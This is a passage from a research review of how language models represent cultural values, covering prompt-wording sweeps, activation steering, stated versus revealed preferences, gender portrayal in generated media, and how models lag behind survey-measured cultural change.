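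Liu and colleagues did not reword the questions or name countries in this test. A stronger test would be to ask the model for the distribution of answers in a named country, such as Nigeria, under ten wordings and report how much the ten stated distributions differ on each question.

The method can also change a study's conclusions. Liu and colleagues found that writing the prompt in a country's own language brought the stated distributions closer to that country's in over 82 percent of their 240 comparisons. Studies that collected single answers had found little or no such benefit. For GPT-5 and China, the score rose from 0.835 to 0.860 with a Chinese prompt and to 0.895 with an English prompt that named the country. Both findings may be right for their own task, so a claim about the effect of language should name the method.

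Prompts that supply more information may also produce steadier answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) had models predict people's answers from other answers the same people had given. Answers consistently differed only slightly across four ways of instructing the model to respond. But persona prompts can still be sensitive to wording. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports systematic differences between simulated people's answers under equivalent wordings, and proposes a significance test designed to remain valid across such wordings.

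### What a defensible sweep reports

A reader can judge a sweep only if the researchers report how its results depend on the design. The evidence above supports the following minimum:

- Results for each order of the options, as well as the average.
- The full text of every wording, chosen before the results are known, and the spread of answers across wordings. The survey's original wording should be among them. Blumer and colleagues' 50 wordings showed that even a request for a "preferred option" can behave unusually.
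- The scale, whether it had a neutral option, and whether the model gave reasons first. Results from different formats should stay separate, because they may answer different questions.
- The share of refusals and unusable answers for each question, language and prompt. Filling these gaps with the middle of the scale would create stability that the model did not show.
- Baselines for comparison, such as random choice, a rule that always picks the first option, and the differences between real countries. Where possible, researchers should also give people the same variations, since wording affects human answers too.
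- The exact model version, the date, the temperature and the system prompt. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that deployed models can change without announcement, while studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model. Nguyen and Ahmad, for instance, queried the closed models on 6 May 2026 and the open ones on 7 July.

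## Checks against internal activations and against behaviour

A chat model may rate obedience in children as unimportant under every wording and option order, and still write bedtime stories in which the obedient child does best. Rewording the question would not reveal this mismatch, so researchers also compare the model's answers with the activations the network computes while answering and with the text it produces when nobody has asked about values.

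### Finding a direction for a value

At each layer of the network, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers. To find a direction for obedience, a researcher runs the model on texts that express the value and texts that do not, averages the activations h over each set, and subtracts:

v = mean(h, value expressed) − mean(h, value not expressed)

The weights of a linear probe also give a direction. They are trained to separate the two sets as accurately as possible, so the probe can rely on a small difference if it is consistent. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) builds on this approach and controls for context when it identifies value directions. The control matters because both methods pick up anything that differs between the sets. If the texts praising obedience mention school more often, the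 direction will partly represent school.

A direction can separate the texts perfectly without affecting any answer. Imagine a network with two activations. The first records whether a passage praises obedience, and the second alone determines the answer to a survey question. A linear probe on the first would be 100 percent accurate, but changing that activation would not change the answer. More generally, suppose the log-odds of answering "important" equal w · h, where h is the vector of activations and w is a fixed vector of weights. Steering along a direction v with strength α replaces h with h + αv, which changes the log-odds by α(w · v). This change is zero whenever v is perpendicular to w. Even when steering does change the answers, it may not show that the direction affects answers in ordinary use, because a large α may produce activations that ordinary text never would.

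### Values with and without an instruction

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the values a model expresses by default, which they call intrinsic, with those it expresses on instruction. They generated answers to 26,334 opening queries from real chatbot conversations, both with an empty system prompt and with one instructing the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers that expressed the value. For each value, the difference between average activations gave an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction, which pointed partly the same way.

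The researchers added these directions to Qwen2.5-7B's activations while it filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. The table shows the average rise in the targeted value on a six-point scale.

| Direction added | English | Average over five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 |
| Intrinsic, minus its overlap with prompted | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Prompted, minus its overlap with intrinsic | 1.31 | 1.62 |

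Directions found in English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of the intervention. But steering also changed free-form answers, and in a benchmark of text-based games, the power direction increased power-seeking while the benevolence direction reduced it. Steering with these directions can therefore change both the values a model states and its choices in a different task.

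For each value, Han and colleagues also calculated one axis that best summarises what the intrinsic and prompted directions share. At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, two components accounted for 72.5 percent of the variance across the ten shared axes, compared with about 22 percent expected for ten unrelated axes of equal length. Plotted on these two components, the values formed groups much like those in Schwartz's circle.

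This result describes how ten average directions are arranged, so it can't be compared with a participation ratio for the answers of simulated people. The labelling may also have produced part of the circle. An answer recommending kindness to strangers could count as both benevolence and universalism. The directions for these two values would then resemble each other because they came from overlapping sets of answers.

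The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476 between pairs. Adding this common difference also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translations more reliably. Answers to persona prompts thus seem to reflect a general tendency to comply, as well as anything specific to the value. This may be one reason persona prompts exaggerate, as they did for obedience in the matched study of simulated Europeans.

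### The default persona as a place among others

Post-training teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined where this character lies among others a model can play. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to act as 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per character. For each character, they averaged the activations over responses that fully played the role and, separately, over those that partly did. This gave 377 to 463 directions per model.

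Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70 percent of the variance among these directions. The first component was nearly the same in all three models and ranged from fantastical characters to ones resembling the assistant. The default assistant lay close to one end of this component and nearer the middle of the others. The characters did not represent countries, so the number of components is not a count of cultural dimensions.

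Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates this structure by running the pretrained version of Gemma on responses written by the post-trained version. They found nearly identical components, so pretraining was enough for the network to distinguish these characters. Because both versions processed the same text, the comparison does not show which characters the pretrained model would produce on its own.

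Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more willing to adopt another identity completely, and stronger steering often led to a mystical, theatrical style. Activations also drifted away from that end without steering in conversations with distressed users or about the model's own nature. A researcher who asks each survey question in a fresh conversation measures the model near the assistant end, and its answers might differ after a long emotional exchange.

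### Steering along the axes of the cultural map

Dang and Masud (2026), in *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, applied steering to the Inglehart–Welzel map. They turned ten WVS topics, such as obedience and faith versus independence, into 600 two-option dilemmas. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. They used 300 dilemmas to find steering directions and the other 300 to test them on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

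Steering the models along one axis of the map also moved them along the other, by 0.7 to 0.9 times as much. Dang and Masud suggest that the models have absorbed a real connection, because countries' scores on the two axes correlate at 0.474. But if both axes have the same spread, a country one point higher on one axis is on average only about 0.47 points higher on the other, which is a weaker link than the steering showed in the models.

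Disruption may explain some of the joint movement. The models started out strongly secular and self-expressive, so anything that made their choices less certain would pull both scores towards the middle. The paper defines the direction for one axis as pointing from survival to self-expression values, yet adding it apparently moved Llama towards survival in all three areas the dilemmas covered (family, workplace and law). The ratio of 0.7 to 0.9 uses absolute values, so it does not show when a score moved in the wrong direction.

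In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, an extended version of the study, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) found that subtracting a direction reversed the shift, which is evidence against disruption as the full explanation. They also tested the dilemmas on 65 Vietnamese respondents, whose survey answers significantly predicted their choices for six of the ten topics. For the other four, a model's choices may have little to do with the value the survey question measures. Combining steering with a detailed description of a country lowered Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53, but the workplace dilemmas remained hard to steer on one axis alone. In the worst case, steering reduced Gemma's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 61 to 53 percent.

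The two papers show that changing a few middle layers can alter a small model's choices in such dilemmas, and that these particular directions do not control the two axes separately. Dang and Masud propose that the network represents both axes as a single feature, but this remains an open question. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the joint movement comes from disruption.

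### Steering towards a letter

A steered model can pick the intended option for the wrong reason. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering directions from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed what the letters meant, kept the directions fixed, and checked whether steering favoured the intended meaning or the old letter.

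With the original letters, steering raised the target's log-likelihood score relative to its alternative by 4.63. Across the five reassignments of the letters, steering favoured the old letter by about 3.4 on average and the intended meaning by only 0.3. In two of the five, it moved the model away from the intended meaning. Someone who tested only the original letters would have concluded that the directions represented social norms.

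The problem was smaller in a second collection of moral judgements, where steering mostly followed the meaning of the options. Gao and colleagues did not test Dang and Masud's directions for the cultural map, but two differences should reduce the problem there. Dang and Masud took their directions from the text of a situation and one option, while Gao and colleagues took theirs from the point just before the answer, after the model had processed the lettered options. The cultural test also randomly assigned the values to A and B, so a constant pull towards one letter should mostly cancel out.

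Directions that work across tasks are better evidence. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that individual steering vectors improved cultural answers across languages and tasks. Most models in the study did more than 10 percent worse when the prompt implied the cultural context instead of stating it. So steering can bring out cultural knowledge that a prompt in the local language fails to elicit.

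### Do fitted utilities motivate a model?

Utilities fitted to paired choices predict other paired choices well. If these utilities were goals in a stronger sense, a model might work harder for outcomes with high utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different religions or countries, saving animals, and adopting policies. These utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices.

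The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judging models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

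| Comparison | First version won | Significant in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The last column counts combinations of model and task. The confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so the average effect is very unlikely to be anywhere near that of an appeal for effort. The judges could clearly detect better writing. The promised outcome could also affect writing quality, since texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts written for no cause. But an outcome such as saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

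This is good evidence that the fitted utilities do not act as incentives in these tasks. We can infer less from it about cultural preferences, which would more plausibly affect the content of a text than its quality. For example, a parent who values obedience may give different advice from one who values independence, but the advice need not be better written. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed.

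### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined how the answer format affects the match between the two in 24 models. For stated preferences, the models compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. For revealed preferences, they chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. The researchers ranked the values by each method and correlated the rankings.

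When the models had to choose one option in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and also rose for other models. When both tasks allowed these answers, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

With only 16 values, unrelated rankings would often correlate at 0.2 or more by chance, so whether Llama appeared to follow its stated values depended on the format. The correlation probably rose to 0.7 because the researchers excluded neutral answers, which removed the comparisons where a model had no clear preference. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers nearly every time, leaving too few choices for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a model rarely takes sides,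 rather than that it acts against its stated values.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into the system prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and the Claude models' choices matched theirs less well than before. Both tasks ask a model to choose between described options, so even the revealed preferences do not directly measure what it does when a user asks for an email or a story.

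### Asking about a role and writing a character

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared models' direct answers about gender roles with the characters the models wrote. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States whether men or women more often perform 22 roles, such as engineer, cook or carer for the elderly, and put the same questions to eight models. The models also wrote material for films, podcasts and other media about a person in each role. The prompts did not mention gender, and the researchers recorded the gender of the main character.

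The direct answers followed local opinion closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 across five general-purpose models. In the generated media, the correlations fell by about 0.23 and the characters shifted towards men by 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to 2. For cooks, the male share rose from 16 percent in the direct answers to 79 percent in the generated media. The average male share across all roles rose from 44 to 66 percent, closer to the 75 percent other researchers have found in film and television.

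The two scales differ, because a direct answer could be "most often women" while a character was usually either a man or a woman. Reducing the direct answers to three levels still left about three quarters of the shift. The shift also cannot simply reflect a habit of always picking the likelier gender, because that habit would have made nearly all the cooks women.

The size of the shift depended on the language of the prompt. In English, it was small and not significant for the three countries outside the United States. It was absent in Hausa, but about twice as large in Swahili and four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba, so testing only in English would have missed most of it.

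Prompting for balanced representation led to overcorrection. The correlation between GPT-5.1's outputs and local opinion fell from 0.45 to −0.22, because women appeared too often in roles that respondents associated with men.

The survey question is about who usually cooks, while the writing task is to create a main character. A human scriptwriter may know that women do most of the cooking and still follow a convention of casting men. The match with film and television suggests that the models learned both the fact and the convention, and that the task determines which one appears in the output. The generated characters therefore do not necessarily reveal a "real" view of gender that the models conceal in their direct answers.

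### Values in conversations with users

Logs of real conversations are the most direct evidence of which values a deployed model expresses. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used a Claude model to identify the values in about 300,000 conversations that called for some judgement. The values Claude expressed often depended on the subject. It emphasised healthy boundaries in relationship advice, for example, and historical accuracy in discussions of disputed events.

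A study of real conversations covers requests that no survey designer would think of, but it lacks the control of a sweep. If conversations in Hindi mention duty to parents more often than those in English, the cause may be the language, the users' questions or the users' own stated values. Researchers could separate these causes by taking real queries, changing only the language or country, and rerunning them on the same frozen model.

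### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose a model leaves obedience out of its lists of good qualities for children but writes stories in which obedient children are rewarded. This could have several explanations, which lead to different predictions. The list may be a poor probe, the model may have a different preference in each context, or post-training may have changed the direct answer while leaving older associations in place.

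If the list is a poor probe, changing only its format should reduce the mismatch. The researcher could let the model call two qualities equally important, vary their order, or ask for an open-ended answer. Work on stated preferences shows that excluding neutral answers may improve the match because fewer pairs are compared, so a fair test uses only pairs on which the model took a side in both formats.

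If the preference depends on context, both results should hold when the prompts are reworded and when new questions and stories are used. Changing the question into a story prompt one feature at a time should then show where the preference changes, for instance when the prompt first asks for fiction. The same difference between questions and stories should also appear in the model before post-training, provided the pretrained version can do both tasks.

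If post-training changed only the direct answer, the pretrained version should favour obedience in both tasks, and the post-trained version should favour it only in its stories. For more evidence, a researcher could look for a direction that separates the two versions' activations on the direct question, then check whether steering the post-trained version back along that direction restores the pretrained version's answer without changing the stories.

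The gender results fit a context-specific preference best. If developers had trained the models to give an egalitarian answer, the models should have answered "equally" for most roles when asked directly, but their answers followed each country's opinions. GPT-4o's ranking of lives in different countries is harder to interpret. It disappeared once the model had a neutral option, which either a poor probe or post-training could explain. The outcomes in the writing competitions included lives saved in different countries, and models did not produce better work for the outcomes they favoured. That is evidence against the ranking being a motive, but it does not rule out an effect on advice or stories in which nobody mentions the value of a life.

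## What is lost when the model stays fixed and the culture moves on

The share of British people who count obedience among the most important qualities for a child fell from half in 1998 to 11 percent in 2022. A frozen model has to represent both dates with one set of weights. If it puts the share at 30 percent, it is clearly wrong about the present, but the error could have several causes with different remedies.

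### How a model and a society come apart

The simplest cause is that people change their minds after the training cutoff, the date of the newest text a model learned from. The British share fell by 39 points in 24 years, or about 1.6 points a year. At that rate, an estimate that was exactly right at the cutoff would be about five points too high three years later, and only a newer survey could reveal the error.

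Training text also comes from many periods. If half the relevant text reflected British opinion in 1998 and half reflected opinion in 2022, a model that learned the average would answer about 30 percent. The real share, if it fell steadily, passed 30 percent around 2010, so the model would seem to describe 2010 without having learned anything specific to that year. A model whose training text stopped in 2010 could give the same answer. Naming the year 2022 in the prompt might correct the first model, but the second would have no text from 2022 to draw on.

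Researchers who used word embeddings could avoid mixing periods by choosing what went into the corpus. The sociologists Nelson and Einhorn write in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* that "the corpus was the perspective". They cite an embedding that Nelson trained on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. It associated both Black and White women with domestic life more than it did men, but it linked Black women more strongly to the economy and White women more strongly to culture, as one would expect in a society built on slavery. A large language model learns from such narratives together with modern newspapers, websites and books in many languages, so it does not correspond to any particular community or moment.

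Nelson and Einhorn also discuss the hypothesis that capable models trained on broad enough data converge on similar internal representations. If it is right, larger models may describe people in general better while becoming less representative of any one group. The survey studies give some reason for optimism about representing particular countries, since naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to those of its people. The evidence that naming a period has a similar effect is much weaker.

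Training also removes much of the context that readers use to interpret a sentence. "Children should be seen and not heard" could be a headmaster's advice, a novelist's mockery of him or a grandchild's complaint about how her family used to live. The surrounding words often show which, but a passage may not state who wrote it, for whom or why. The amount of text about a value is a poor measure of how many people hold it, because people may write less about a norm that everyone accepts than about one under attack.

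The survey questions change too. The WVS offered ten qualities for children in its fourth and fifth waves, and eleven in the seventh, which included good manners. If respondents picked five qualities at random, the extra option would lower each quality's score from 50 to about 45 percent, so obedience could lose almost five points without any change in what people value. The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. "Signing a petition", which counts towards self-expression values on the Inglehart–Welzel map, usually meant signing on paper in 1999 and often means clicking a link today.

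Post-training adds the preferences of a later period. People compare a model's responses shortly before its release, and they may reward answers that suit the present even when the question is about the past. Nelson and Einhorn warn that a model can get the facts of a period right and still reason with today's moral assumptions. The term "African-American" in a description of 1914 is easy to spot, but a modern view of why people obeyed their parents is harder to detect. Post-training can also hide the effect of old text, because a bias towards the present may cancel a bias towards the past in some answers but not others.

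### Forty countries over two decades

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether models follow cultural change. It uses data from the fourth to seventh waves of the WVS, collected between about 1999 and 2023. It covers the 40 countries that took part in the seventh wave and had data from at least three of the four waves. Fourteen countries had data from all four waves and 26 from three, giving 134 combinations of country and wave.

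The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and asked each model to state what share of a population would choose each option. One prompt described only "a population of adults", another named the country, and a third named the country and the year of the survey. They asked each question ten times and averaged the stated distributions.

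To place countries and models on the same map, they converted each average answer x into a standard score:

z = s(x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across all WVS respondents, and s is +1 or −1, set so that higher scores always mean more secular-rational or more self-expressive answers. The position on each axis is the average of its scores, eight for the traditional to secular-rational axis and five for the other. For obedience, μ is 0.379, σ is 0.485 and s is −1, so Nigeria's 58 percent gives a score of −0.41 and Britain's 12 percent gives +0.53. Because obedience is one of eight components, the 46-point gap separates the two countries by only about 0.12 on the axis.

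Countries are on average 0.40 from the centre of the map, so placing every country at the centre would give an average error of about 0.40. The table shows how far the models' placements were from those in the latest survey, and which survey wave they most resembled. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Countries nearest their latest wave | Average lag in years | Average lag in waves |
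|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 56% | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 58% | 4.7 | 0.69 |
| Waves chosen at random | | | 30% | | 1.19 |

When the prompt named no country, every model did worse than a baseline that put all countries at the centre. Argentina and Uruguay were among the five countries placed closest to each model's default answers. The United States was among the five for every model except Claude, but was never the closest.

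Naming the country cut the error by more than half. The models were most accurate for Iran, with an average error of 0.09, and least accurate for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. People write a great deal online in most of these countries' languages, so a shortage of text does not easily explain the errors. Claude also placed countries too close together on the traditional to secular-rational axis, with only 65 percent of the real spread.

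### Testing the lag

Daryani and colleagues measured temporal lag by prompting each model without naming a year, then finding the survey wave closest to where the model placed the country. The lag is the number of years between that wave and the country's latest one. They left out four countries whose positions had barely changed. Across the other 36, the average lag was between 4.5 and 7.0 years.

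This does not yet show that the models' picture of the world is out of date, because a lag can never be negative. It is zero if the nearest wave is the latest and positive if the nearest wave is older. Errors therefore can't cancel out, and a single misplaced country makes the average positive. The paper compares the lags only with zero, but even a model with no bias towards the past would be very unlikely to average zero.

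A simple baseline is to choose a wave at random for each country. Fourteen of the 36 countries have four waves, for which the average lag would be 1.5 waves. The other 22 have three, for which it would be 1. The overall average is

(14 × 1.5 + 22 × 1) / 36 ≈ 1.19 waves

Random choice would also pick the latest wave for 30 percent of countries, a figure calculated here and not given in the paper. All four models had shorter lags than random choice, but Claude's 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.69 to 1.25 waves, includes the random value, and GPT-5.5's interval extends up to it.

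Random choice is a weak baseline, because the models' placements are clearly related to the countries' positions. A better baseline would start from the latest position and add realistic errors in random directions. Suppose a country moves 0.10 in a straight line between waves, and the model's errors average 0.18 and follow a normal distribution on each axis. The placement would then be nearest to an older wave about 36 percent of the time. With three waves, the average lag would be about half a wave, or roughly three years if waves are six years apart. The 0.10 step is an assumption, and countries that move further would show a shorter lag, but a large part of the reported lag could come from ordinary placement error.

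Qwen's results support this suspicion. Most of the countries became more secular and more self-expressive over the period. On average, Qwen placed countries too far in both directions (by 0.067 and 0.118), ahead of the latest surveys, yet its measured lag is 4.7 years. Qwen may still lag for some countries, but a general preference for the past can't explain the average.

Every model was closest on average to the latest wave, which is also evidence against a lag of a full wave. The gap was smallest for Claude, at 0.180 from the latest wave and 0.184 from the one before, so its picture of the culture may lie between the two.

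Researchers could test whether a model's errors are random or come from an outdated picture of each country. They could measure how far the model's error for each country points in the direction the country moved between its previous position and its latest one, counting the opposite direction as negative. Random errors would average about zero, while a model with an outdated picture would have a negative average.

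A true lag would also not measure how far the models are behind the present. The latest survey in Argentina and the United States dates from 2017, so a lag of zero there means that the models match public opinion from that year.

### How much, when and in which direction

Models also understate change in a test that does not depend on choosing a nearest wave. Daryani and colleagues gave the models the year of each survey and compared the resulting path with the country's real one. Depending on the model, the overall direction was within 90 degrees of the real one for 83 to 92 percent of the 36 countries that moved. But in ten countries with a clear path, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, the median distance the models moved was only 45 to 68 percent of the real distance. They call this understatement of change temporal flattening.

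The shortfall is less certain outside those ten countries. Across all 36, the median was 61 percent for Claude and 90 percent for Qwen, and only the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly below 100. Some of the movement in the surveys may also come from changes in the sample or the questionnaire, which we shouldn't expect a model to reproduce. In the four stable countries, the models moved further than the surveys did, with medians from 0.113 to 0.170, compared with 0.097 in the surveys. Random variation could explain this, because it increases the measured distance.

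Most countries moved the same way, so a model could get the direction right without any country-specific information. The researchers therefore tested whether the models captured the timing of change. Suppose a country becomes more secular between 2001 and 2006, then more self-expressive between 2006 and 2012. A model that captures this timing moves the country along one axis first and then along the other. Each of its steps points in the same direction as the real one, giving a cosine of 1, and swapping the two steps lowers the cosines to 0. A model that captures only the general trend moves the country diagonally both times, so its cosines are 0.71 in either order.

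The researchers shuffled each model's steps in this way and subtracted the average cosine after shuffling from the original one. The difference was 0.123 for Gemini, 0.085 for Claude, 0.049 for GPT-5.5 and 0.003 for Qwen. Only Gemini's and Claude's differences were distinguishable from zero, and Claude's only barely. In the 14 countries with four waves, where there are more ways to shuffle, the differences rose to 0.204, 0.158, 0.101 and 0.028, and only Qwen's could be due to chance. When the researchers left out the nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's difference was distinguishable from zero. This is fair evidence that Gemini's steps reflect something about when societies changed, and there is weaker evidence for Claude and GPT-5.5. Qwen moved countries furthest, but there was no sign that the timing of its steps matched the real changes.

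Reversals are a harder test because following the general trend gives the wrong answer. In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), the surveyed path turned by 129 to 169 degrees. A model passed if it turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and moved at least half as far around the turn as the country did. Across four models and six countries, 4 of 24 cases passed: Japan for Claude and GPT-5.5, Indonesia for GPT-5.5, and Jordan for Gemini. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned by 150 degrees, close to the country's 146, but moved only 19 percent as far.

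Even four successes may be an overcount, because sharp turns can occur by chance. Seven of the 24 cases had a sharp enough turn. If a model's steps pointed in random directions, about eight would, since the angle between steps would be at least 120 degrees a third of the time. Models mostly follow a trend, so a realistic baseline would be lower, but the study does not report one. It could be estimated by counting how often the same models make sharp turns in countries that never reversed.

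Adding the latest survey year to the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01. This is a weak test of whether dates affect the answers, because a prompt without a year also refers to roughly the present. Prompts with earlier years did move countries in broadly the right direction.

A more basic uncertainty is how far the positions depend on the prompt. The study used one set of instructions throughout and cites Liu and colleagues as evidence that stated distributions are insensitive to wording. But Liu and colleagues' test shows only that a ranking of countries is stable. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked one small model for single answers, a change of tone alone moved it a long way on the map. Steps between waves are small, so the study would be worth repeating with several wordings. Daryani and colleagues also point out that a model's failure to follow a country's path under survey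 prompts does not prove that the information is missing from its weights.

### Why the latest wave may fit best

Liu and colleagues had earlier compared models with the fifth, sixth and seventh WVS waves, using 75 questions shared by all three. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest wave best. In the larger study, the latest wave was also the closest on average. The two studies differ mainly in method, since averaging over countries can make the latest wave the best match even when an older wave is the best match for many individual countries.

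The earlier study is less informative about time than it seems. For each model, the researchers used the seventh wave to select only countries whose answers the model matched about as well as the average of all human answers did, which favours that wave in the comparison. A model's default answers may also stay fixed while societies move towards them. If the default is secular and tolerant, and a country becomes more so over 15 years, the country's latest wave will fit best even if the model has learned nothing about when the change took place.

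The researchers suggest two other reasons. The annotators whose judgements shape post-training live in the present, and the growth of social media and mobile internet has made recent text more plentiful. Neither has been tested. Comparing a pretrained model with its post-trained version on all three waves would help tell them apart, because only the annotator explanation predicts that the preference for the latest wave appears or grows during post-training.

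### Old ideas about taste

The map of values covers religion, tolerance and trust, and survey results on these topics are widely discussed. Musical taste is a different kind of test, because people write a lot about what a genre stands for and much less about who listens to it. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American survey on the arts. Each persona prompt began "It is 2012" and gave the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered whether that person liked each of 17 genres. Running 60 simulations per person produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

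Real respondents liked 24 percent of the genres on average, while the simulated ones liked between 40 and 46 percent. Twenty-six percent of real respondents liked gospel, compared with 76 to 89 percent of simulated ones.

In the real answers, richer people were hardly more likely to enjoy classical music, opera or jazz once age, education and other attributes were taken into account, but the models' answers did link higher income to liking these genres. The table shows how much the chance of liking each genre rose with each unit of logged income.

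| Genre | Real respondents | Added by the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Classical music | 0.006 | 0.096 |
| Jazz | 0.007 | 0.078 |
| Blues | −0.004 | 0.067 |
| Opera | −0.004 | 0.025 |

If the logarithm is natural, doubling a person's income would raise the chance of liking classical music by about 7 points in the simulation and by 0.4 points in reality. Ma and colleagues describe the simulated pattern as a return to the mid-twentieth century, when taste in the United States followed class much more closely.

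The age results may have a similar origin. Real fans of alternative rock in 2012 were only slightly younger than other people, but the simulated fans were much younger, possibly because listeners grow older while the articles that call their music youthful stay in the training text. Models can still be up to date about other tastes, as suggested by their preference for names that were fashionable for American babies in 2020.

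The study does not prove that the models learned these links from old text, since it compares them only with 2012. The models also exaggerated differences between men and women and between racial groups. For example, liking Broadway musicals was 11 points more common among real women than among comparable men, and the simulation widened that gap by another 45 points. A general tendency to stereotype personas would explain the results for income, age and sex, even if old text played no part. The same survey asked about music from 1982 onwards, so the two explanations can be tested directly. Outdated tastes should match the 1982 answers better than the 2012 answers, while caricatures should be too extreme for both years.

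The models also got wrong which tastes go together. The researchers measured the association between every pair of genres on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was nearly the same for real people (0.264) and simulated ones (0.247), but across the 136 pairs the two sets of associations had a correlation of only 0.06. The association between blues and classic rock was 0.40 for real people and 0.04 for simulated ones, while the one between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 for real people and 0.61 for simulated ones. A participation ratio depends only on the average squared association, so it could miss this kind of distortion completely.

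Ma and colleagues conjecture that models have learned what people say about genres, such as that opera is for the elite, instead of how tastes are distributed. If they are right, a newer training cutoff would not fix the problem, because people may keep saying that opera is for the elite long after this stops being true of audiences.

### When the instrument changes as well

A researcher could try to follow cultural change by asking the newest model the same questions every year. Suppose the share of lists that include obedience falls from 20 to 12 percent between two versions. The new training text may reflect a change in society, but the developer may also have filtered the text differently, changed the post-training or rewritten the system prompt. These changes can have large effects, as when an update to Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed its preference between pedestrians and passengers in the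 Moral Machine experiments.

With hosted models, there is also a risk that the provider changes the version without changing the name. Many companies offer dated versions, but researchers do not always use or report them. Ma and colleagues give dates for GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19 February 2025), but identify DeepSeek R1 only by the name of the service, "deepseek-reasoner". Liu and colleagues identify a dated version of GPT-4 but list GPT-5 only as "gpt-5". If someone repeated either study and got a different result, they could not be sure they had tested the same model.

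A researcher can use an open-weight model as a control by keeping a copy of its files. If its answers stay the same while the hosted model's answers change, the prompts and scoring probably didn't cause the change. The researcher can also run the old and new versions of a hosted model on the same prompts in the same week, before the provider retires the old one. The difference between their answers shows how much of a later change comes from the switch in versions.

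Once a company retires a closed model, nobody can make this comparison. Saved outputs are still useful, and Daryani and colleagues have published theirs (58,188 rows) along with their code. Other researchers can use these outputs to calculate a better baseline for the lag, but not to find out how the same models would have answered under a different wording.

Newer models also learn from text that older models wrote, which could carry old values forward. In a simplified case, let c be the share of people who hold a view at the time of each new model, and m the share the model learns. If a fraction s of the relevant text comes from the previous model and the rest from people, then

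mₜ = (1 − s) cₜ + s mₜ₋₁

If opinion changes at a steady rate and each model gets a share s of its training text from the previous model, the models end up s / (1 − s) generations behind. The lag is a quarter of a generation when s is a fifth, and a full generation when s is half. The real effect depends on how developers select the text and whether the older model's answers were accurate, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.

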